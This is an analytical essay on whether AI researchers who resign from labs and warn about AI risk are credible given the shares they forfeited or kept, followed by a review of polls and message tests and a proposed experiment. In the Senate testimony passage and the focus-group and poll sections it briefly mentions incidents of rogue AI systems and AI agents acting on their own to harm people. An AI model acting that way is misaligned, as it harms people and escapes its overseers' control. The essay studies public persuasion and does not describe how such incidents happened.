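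Two months after his dismissal he published an essay about the future of AI that went viral, and he then built an investment fund, Situational Awareness, on its argument. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into*, put the fund at $1.5 billion. It grew much larger before bets on AI stocks, made with borrowed money, nearly destroyed it in July 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, gave its size as $45 billion before the crisis and $10 billion after it. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* put its size before the crisis at more than $20 billion. Roytburg's figure may be higher because it includes investments bought with borrowed money. The fund's fees aren't public, but even a fee of 1 per cent a year on $10 billion would be $100 million, about a hundred times the equity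 he turned down.

Leike's move was much more ordinary. The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic* reported that he would work on overseeing AI systems, as he had at OpenAI. Any Anthropic shares he received in 2024 have probably risen a great deal in value, but his holding is not public.

Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a scenario for the arrival of superhuman AI with two endings, one in which companies race ahead and one in which they slow down. *AI 2027* lists "experience at OpenAI" among its sources, so his old job still lends him authority. The project has more than 29,000 newsletter subscribers.

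The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026 suffered the clearest career damage. The Wall Street Journal identified them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). OpenAI reportedly accused them of sharing sensitive information with an outside safety organisation. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the three accused the company of putting corporate interests above safety.

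Two months is too short to know whether the dismissals will permanently damage their careers. If OpenAI's account is right, it dismissed them for breaking rules, not for raising concerns. But colleagues thinking of speaking out may now expect to lose more by doing so, which would make their warnings better evidence of sincerity.

### What they could foresee

A gain can only have motivated someone who expected it. Leike was one of the best-known researchers in his field, so he could be fairly confident that a rival would hire him. But he could not have known that Anthropic would go public two and a half years later at a price that made many of its staff rich.

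When Kokotajlo left in April 2024, he could expect approval from people who worry about AI, and probably a job among them, since he had worked at a safety organisation before. He could not have known that the exit contract would leak within weeks and make his refusal to sign it famous, or that he would keep the equity. *AI 2027* appeared a year later, and its success depended on the work of five authors as well as his reputation.

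That fame is also a risk, because the scenario has a year in its title and people will judge him by it. In November 2025 its authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reported that Kokotajlo still put the chance of AI outperforming every human expert before 2029 at more than 50 per cent. If AI hasn't done so by then, he will lose some of the standing he gained.

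Aschenbrenner did not choose to leave OpenAI, so he cannot have left in order to start a fund. The prospect of a fund might still have made it easier to turn down the equity, and he was already discussing one publicly by June 2024. But when he had just lost his job, he could hardly have counted on managing billions.

Leike's and Mrinank Sharma's recent resignation posts had drawn about 7 million views between them, so Coxon could reasonably have hoped for an audience of that size. No earlier resignation would have led him to expect the 150 million views he got.

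### The argument that warnings pay

A sceptic might say that these people gave up less than it seems. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025. At that rate, someone who left after three years would leave with about $4.5 million in vested shares. Rival companies want to hire departing researchers, and so do nonprofits, which value inside experience. Journalists, podcasters and legislators want to hear from them, and the more alarming the message, the more people share it.

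The nonprofits also depend partly on AI wealth. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the nonprofit Redwood Research was running on a $36 million grant, and that more such funding was expected once AI companies listed on the stock market. A researcher who moves to a nonprofit may therefore still benefit indirectly when AI companies do well.

Talk of danger could also raise the value of the shares a researcher keeps, because a technology that might overpower humanity sounds as if it could also replace most workers. Aschenbrenner is the best example of someone whose investments match his forecasts. His fund held an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic before the company listed. In a letter to investors dated 24 November 2026, he predicted "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 and favoured Anthropic as an investment, according to Dina (2026) in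 *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*.

His fund would lose money if AI stalled, so it shows that he takes his own forecast of rapid progress seriously. It doesn't show that he fears a catastrophe, which would destroy the value of his shares.

A warning can also lower a company's value, because it may lead to regulation. Suppose investors see a 20 per cent chance that AI will become powerful enough to make a company worth $10 trillion, and otherwise expect it to be worth nothing. They also see a 10 per cent chance of new rules that would halve that value. The company is then worth 0.2 × $10 trillion × 0.95, or $1.9 trillion.

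| Effect of the warning | Chance of powerful AI | Chance of strict rules | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 20% | 10% | $1.90 trillion |
| Mostly makes AI sound powerful | 22% | 15% | $2.04 trillion |
| Also makes strict rules likely | 22% | 30% | $1.87 trillion |

These numbers are invented, but they suggest how to tell the two kinds of warning apart. Someone who wanted to raise share prices would describe AI as terrifyingly powerful and ask for very little action. Coxon instead proposed limiting training to 5 per cent of AI computing power. Kokotajlo made a similar proposal to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend around half their computing power on AI research and development, and suggested cutting that share to, for example, 10 per cent (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

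Executives' public statements are a rough test of whether talk of extinction is good for business. In late 2024 The Obsolete Newsletter compared statements by the heads of the largest technology companies and found that only Elon Musk explicitly called AI a threat to human existence. Google's Sundar Pichai came closest, acknowledging that humanity might lose control of AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Nvidia's value had grown from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years, so the company evidently did not need talk of extinction to attract investors.

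The newsletter also argued that Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had softened their public warnings as their companies grew. In 2015 Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By late 2023 he said he did not think everyone would go extinct, and in a 2024 essay he did not mention extinction.

But start-ups may profit from alarm more than established companies, because they have to persuade investors to pay for something that does not exist yet. A reader of the newsletter suggested that Altman could have played up the danger while OpenAI needed support and played it down once it had customers. The newsletter's author largely agreed this was possible but guessed that Altman had believed his early warnings. Altman and others at OpenAI were sounding alarmed again by September 2026, with a stock market listing ahead. Their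 renewed alarm could be marketing or a response to the summer's incidents.

### Why the gains are a weak explanation

Even if warnings raise valuations, an individual researcher would gain little. A researcher who forfeits $2 million at one company and holds $5 million of shares in another would need those shares to rise by 40 per cent to break even. If the warning raised their price by 1 per cent, which would be a remarkable effect for one post, the researcher would gain $50,000.

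A warning goes most directly against self-interest when it targets something the speaker still owns. Kokotajlo told the senators that OpenAI had let outside investigators examine only one of several incidents involving rogue AI systems, and had given them just six days on its premises. He urged the government to intervene, which would go against his financial interest if he still owns his OpenAI equity.

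Defenders of departing researchers can also point to the pay they gave up. In the two years and eight months after Kokotajlo left, an OpenAI employee paid the 2025 average would have received about $4 million in stock. That figure is only a rough guide to his loss, because the average includes senior staff and comes from a record year. Still, a small nonprofit is unlikely to have made up the difference. This defence doesn't apply to Aschenbrenner, who gained far more than he lost, and there is no sign that Leike took a pay cut. Coxon could still return to the industry, so how much he has lost isn't settled yet.

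Departing researchers could usually have stayed silent, and they would often have lost less by doing so. John Schulman moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in August 2024 without criticising OpenAI. Leike could probably have done the same, so his new job may explain why he left but not why he accused OpenAI of neglecting safety.

Leike may also have taken a bigger risk than the move to Anthropic suggests. He published his criticism on 17 May 2024, five days before OpenAI said it would release former staff from their non-disparagement agreements. Nobody has reported whether he signed the standard agreement or negotiated different terms. If he still had vested equity that depended on signing and keeping quiet, he risked losing it.

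### Compared with what?

A researcher's loss from leaving is separate from her loss from speaking. Suppose staying is worth S to her, leaving quietly is worth Q, and leaving and warning the public is worth W. She loses S − Q by leaving and a further Q − W by speaking. News reports about lost shares usually describe the first loss, but only the second helps listeners judge why she spoke.

By speaking out instead of leaving quietly, Aschenbrenner gave up nearly $1 million in equity, which he could have had by signing. Kokotajlo risked losing $1.7 million. Coxon would have lost his Anthropic shares either way. If he valued the attention more than any friendships or job offers he lost by speaking out, he was better off than if he had left quietly.

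People care about what their friends and colleagues think as well as about money. A warning can cost a researcher millions and still raise her standing among people who fear AI. Stuart Russell called the "Right to Warn" letter "quite brave and effective" in The Drum's *AI researchers with ties to OpenAI and Google speak up*. The NZ Herald reported that the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig worked for the letter's organisers for free.

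A researcher who leaves a company may not lose its social circle either. Aschenbrenner described the AI world as small, with the same few people running the leading companies' models and meeting at the same parties. After OpenAI fired him, he hosted happy hours for researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Roytburg.

In the earlier example of a researcher with $2 million in unvested shares, a pretender would also quit if the private benefit exceeded $1.9 million. That benefit includes approval, so a researcher who valued her friends' admiration at $2 million might quit even if she privately doubted the danger.

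What a researcher would lose by staying also matters. Someone whose friends think that building AI is wrong loses standing with them if she stays, so she gives up less overall by resigning than an engineer whose friends all work at the company. Even if both forfeit the same shares, the engineer's resignation would be better evidence of alarm, though outsiders can seldom measure these social pressures.

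### Sacrifices that outsiders can check

A sacrifice is easiest to check when it follows from a written rule and a date. Anthropic or any of its employees could contradict Coxon if he misstated the vesting period or how long he worked there. The leaked contract similarly supports Kokotajlo's account of the threat he faced, though the value of his equity is his own estimate. The public has only Aschenbrenner's word that he refused nearly $1 million.

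It also helps if the loss is complete, which Kokotajlo's was not. Lost future pay is harder to establish, because it depends on how long someone would have stayed and how the share price would have changed.

Now that Anthropic is publicly listed, anyone can look up its share price, so a researcher who leaves could publish the number of shares she forfeited and readers could work out their value. Readers would still need to see her grant letter to check that number, because companies do not publish ordinary employees' grants.

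The holdings a researcher keeps are harder to check than the ones she loses. US law requires directors and senior executives of listed companies to report their shares, but it doesn't require this of ordinary researchers. They have an obvious reason to mention a loss and less reason to mention a stake in a rival. Coxon disclosed that he had OpenAI equity, but not how much. A departing researcher who wanted to be believed could publish how much she lost and how much she still holds, along with any job offer or investment plan, before her warning made her well known.

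## Opinion polls and message tests on AI warnings

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether departing researchers are more believable when they disclose which shares they lost and which they kept. Nobody seems to have published a randomised test in which people read the same AI warning from a former lab employee, an executive, an academic, an official or an ordinary person, either. Researchers have tested related questions, and pollsters asked Americans a great deal about AI in September 2026. Their results help show what a sacrifice could plausibly change, but they can't measure its effect.

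### Tests that changed the speaker or the evidence

The closest randomised test concerned AI's effect on the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Four groups read a short text, attributed to a scientist or a journalist, about the energy AI can save or the energy it consumes. The fifth group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to +100. The table gives the difference from the group that read nothing.

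| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Changing the message moved the average rating by about 50 points, while changing the speaker moved it by at most 2. The speaker had a statistically significant effect on only one of the many outcomes, people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge, and that effect could easily be due to chance.

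This is weak evidence about resignations because the two speakers were so alike. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientific expertise. Neither speaker had an obvious stake in the answer, so Eagly's model would predict little difference between them. The experiment did not vary what the speakers stood to gain, which is the main difference between an executive and a researcher who has forfeited shares.

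In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals used dials to register their reactions as they listened to a script. The first script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason people should worry about catastrophe. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The conservatives' reaction is a little surprising because Musk had campaigned for Donald Trump in 2024, but the script named all three men, so the results don't show how conservatives would have reacted to Musk alone.

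In the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect" and said catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to participants.

The incident may well have caused the change, but Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random or say how many took part. It also changed other parts of the script, adding an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction. And it compared a speaker with an event, not with another speaker. Conservatives who doubted three rich executives might have believed someone who had given up a fortune, or they might have wanted a real example no matter who was speaking.

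Participants in the first round supported six specific policies, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. One such policy would require companies to report worrying incidents. A departing researcher who wants those policies may not need to convince anyone that AI could cause human extinction.

People can also accept a warning from someone they otherwise distrust. In May 2026, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) showed people one of Musk's warnings about AI and asked for their reactions in their own words. The warning resonated with many, but a majority did not trust Musk to manage the risk.

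### Tests of the message

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wanted to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and the least compelling of four messages.

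Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method produces a ranking, so some theme has to come last even if every message would move people to act. It also measures which message people find compelling, and someone who believes that AI might cause extinction could still prefer a petition about jobs. None of the messages came from a named speaker whose sacrifice might have changed the result. The test took place before the incidents of summer 2026, and Engagious' second round hints that people may take extinction messages more seriously after hearing about a real incident.

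Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by arguing that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Each explanation is plausible, but the message test measured none of them.

A poll of 3,008 registered voters supports the distinction between believing in a danger and wanting to act on it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both. Roughly 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely therefore named AI, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of everyone else.

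Those two rates are practically the same after rounding. A resignation might therefore persuade people that AI will probably kill everyone without making them much more likely to vote based on that belief. But the poll was taken in May and June 2026, and priorities may have shifted after the summer.

### An audience surveyed before and after

In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes answering questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, before taking questions from the audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey before and after the event.

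The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but that exaggerates the change because people chose from ranges such as 40–60 and 60–80 per cent. When the median is near the edge of a range, it can jump 20 points if a few people switch ranges. Most people, 61 per cent, did not change their answer.

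| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. If that holds more widely, Jacob Coxon's post had an advantage over earlier resignations because it reached so many people who had probably never heard an AI risk warning. But there were only 15 newcomers, and the two experts who lowered their estimates are too few to show that expertise makes people resistant to such warnings.

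The event had no control group. After an hour's discussion of a danger, people may feel they ought to report more worry, even anonymously. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because they were unconvinced, the 89 who remained would look more persuadable than the full audience. Their initial answers were also unusual compared with those of AI researchers, who gave an average of 16 per cent on a similar question in 2023.

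Soares had not resigned from an AI company or given up a fortune, and everyone in the room could predict what he would say. If the event did change minds, that suggests an hour of argument can produce some of the persuasion people attribute to sacrifice. Only a second event, with a former lab employee making the same arguments, could show whether a sacrifice would have added anything.

In a pilot test described on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wilson had people spend about three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks, and 79 per cent said they had become more concerned. But they were judging their own change of mind, and could easily guess which answer he hoped for.

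### What the September polls asked about trust

On 13 September 2026, five days after Coxon's post, the polling firm Public First began surveying 2,064 American adults for Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 17 per cent of respondents thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate.

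The same poll included the nearest thing to a measure of whether the public thinks AI warnings are sincere. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they are saying, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. Those leaders had given up nothing, so a sacrifice would do little to change the minds of the half who already thought them sincere. It could do more to persuade the 26 per cent, or the remaining quarter who chose neither answer.

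People can believe that an executive such as Altman is sincerely frightened and still not trust him or want him in charge. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 per cent who had none. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of five countries in which 42 per cent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 per cent thought they did.

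This distrust might help departing researchers, because they have just broken with people most Americans distrust, but it might hurt them if it extends to everyone who has worked for an AI company. None of these results covers former employees, and there seems to be no published figure for how many Americans had heard of Coxon's resignation or knew about his shares.

In the Politico poll, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk but only about half thought the AI leaders were sincere, so at least one person in eight saw the risk without thinking the leaders sincere. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) therefore overstates the results when it concludes that the public was largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". Many Americans were also worried well before the poll. In 2023, 46 per cent of the 20,810 adults YouGov surveyed were very or somewhat concerned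 that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth".

The public's main worry also differs from the one most departing researchers describe. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published ten days after Coxon's post, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

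### Which polls can show a change

Comparing polls from before and after the resignation can be misleading because small differences in wording can produce large differences in the answers. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development and 31 per cent wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent chose to slow down. Apparently, many people who choose a pause when the alternative is to continue would choose a milder option if offered one.

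Comparing different questions can even make worry appear to fall. In May 2026, 71 per cent of Americans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In October, 64 per cent said so in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Because different pollsters ran the two surveys, the gap does not show that Americans became less worried.

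Comparing Quinnipiac's own polls with each other can also mislead, because the questions differed. In March, 80 per cent of respondents were concerned "about AI". In September, 73 per cent had a much more specific concern, that future AI could threaten human survival.

Only repeated questions avoid this problem. Quinnipiac University Poll asked in its March survey, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, and asked again in its September survey. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares concern about human extinction with 2023 levels. Gallup (2026) has repeatedly asked whether AI does more harm than good, and lets respondents answer that it does equal amounts of each.

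| Question and group | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life, all adults | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) |
| YouGov: the same, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) |
| Gallup: more harm than good, all adults | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |

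Of these questions, only Quinnipiac's has known results from both before and after September's events. The two polls were six months apart, and the results hardly changed. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the margin on the change is about 4.7 points (3.3 × √2), so the true change was probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3.

That makes a large rise in general pessimism unlikely, but the question is about daily life. A person could become more afraid of extinction in 2030 and still find AI useful at work in 2026. To test the effect of a warning like Coxon's, Quinnipiac would have needed to ask its question about human survival in March as well.

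YouGov did ask about extinction repeatedly, and it reported that concern about AI ending the human race rose during 2025, which suggests that worry was growing well before Coxon resigned. However, someone may be "very concerned" because they think extinction is likely, or because it would be terrible even though it is unlikely. The answers might therefore not reflect the effect of a warning that changed only people's estimates of the odds.

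The growing political gap is the most important change in YouGov's figures. Liberals and conservatives were about equally worried in 2023 but now differ by 17 points. In a survey from 18 to 21 September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The gap was smaller in the Politico poll, where 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 per cent of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. If the parties do polarise, the experiments on party endorsements suggest that which party has taken up the warning will matter more than the shares a researcher gave up.

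### Why a rise would not show that the sacrifice worked

If a poll had asked about extinction on 7 September and again a week later, and worry had jumped, Coxon's resignation would be only one possible explanation. His former colleagues had publicly agreed with him, and news of the summer's incidents was still spreading. On 12 September, the day before Politico's poll began, news also broke that Amodei wanted the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing AI development, an idea Musk and Altman endorsed.

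News that seems unrelated to AI risk could also affect polls. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, reading about AI's energy use lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points on the 200-point scale. A local argument about a data centre could therefore increase the concern recorded in a poll on AI risk in the same week as a resignation.

The rise would not show that Coxon's sacrifice persuaded people, even if his post caused all of it. Everyone who heard about the shares had also heard the warning, and most of the post's views came before reports of the missed vesting date. Unchanged poll results would not show that sacrifice fails to persuade, either, because the effect might be too small to detect. If 40 per cent of adults heard that Coxon had given up shares, and this changed the minds of 3 per cent of them (roughly the effect of a surprising newspaper endorsement),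 national opinion would move by 1.2 points. A pollster would need about 27,000 people in each of two polls to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that change.

Surveying the same people twice would measure a change in opinion more precisely than surveying two separate samples. If individuals' answers correlate at 0.7 from one wave to the next, the margin of error on the change falls by almost half. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a panel of about 1,300 adults who answered questions about AI in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. A third wave could measure the change since the summer quite precisely, but it could not show which event caused it. Asking respondents whether they had heard of the resignation would not isolate its effect, because people who follow AI closely would also have heard about the other events.

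### The missing experiment

An experiment could avoid these problems by giving everyone the same warning and randomly varying the speaker's circumstances. The warning might be 150 words long and make two claims, one that a company had skipped a safety test and one that AI could kill everyone within ten years. Including both would show whether a sacrifice adds more credibility to a claim about conduct than to a forecast.

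The experiment needs two parts, because an ordinary member of the public has no AI shares to give up. In the first part, the speaker would be a former researcher, a current researcher, a chief executive, an academic, an official or a member of the public, with no mention of money. In the second part, the speaker would always be a former researcher. Readers would learn how much she forfeited by resigning (nothing, $2 million or $20 million) and what AI shares she still held (none, $5 million in her old company or $5 million in a rival), which makes nine versions. A control group would read no warning.

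Readers would then answer separate questions about how likely she is to believe what she wrote, how much they like her, and how likely each claim is to be true. Half of them should answer the questions about the claims first, in case thinking about her character affects their answers. The experimenters should also ask a separate group what they expect each speaker to say, as Wood did. They should question the readers again a month later, because the effect of Berinsky's corrections had faded by then.

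Measuring sincerity and belief separately also makes it possible to say whether readers respond too much or too little. Let s be the chance a reader gives that the speaker is sincere. Let b₁ be what the reader would believe about the danger if certain she was sincere, and b₀ if certain she was pretending. The reader's actual belief should then be:

b = s × b₁ + (1 − s) × b₀

In the earlier example of an observer who starts at 10 per cent, b₁ was 25 per cent and b₀ was 10 per cent. If news of the forfeited shares raises s from 50 to 80 per cent, belief in the danger should rise from 17.5 to 22 per cent. A much larger rise would suggest that readers were treating the sacrifice as evidence about AI. A smaller rise might mean that they were giving the news too little weight, or that the sacrifice had lowered b₁ by making her look like a zealot. The experimenters could ask readers for b₁ and b₀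 directly, although some would find hypothetical questions hard.

Detecting a rise of 4.5 points takes a fairly large sample. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 30 points, the experiment needs about 700 readers for each amount forfeited, or 2,100 for the second part. That is about the size of Brodeur and colleagues' study. Testing whether owning shares in a rival company cancels the benefit of a sacrifice would take several times as many readers.

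| Possible result | Most natural interpretation |
|---|---|
| Sincerity rises with the loss, but belief does not | Readers think she means it but do not treat that as evidence about AI |
| Sincerity and belief are the same after losses of $2 million and $20 million, and higher than after no loss | A clear sacrifice helps, but its size does not |
| Liking falls while belief rises | Readers resent her and are persuaded anyway |
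| The loss helps only if she holds no shares in a rival | Readers look at her remaining interests as well as what she gave up |

The experiment would still overstate the effect of sacrifice, because every participant would read about the money, while many people on a real news site see only the headline. Another version could put the forfeited amount in the headline for some readers and in the last paragraph for others.

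Researchers could also use facts about a real case instead of an invented speaker. They could show participants Coxon's warning and tell some that he left before his Anthropic shares vested, some that he kept shares in OpenAI, some both facts, and some neither. Many Americans have already seen his post, so the researchers would first need to ask participants whether they had seen it, and then analyse those who had as a separate group.
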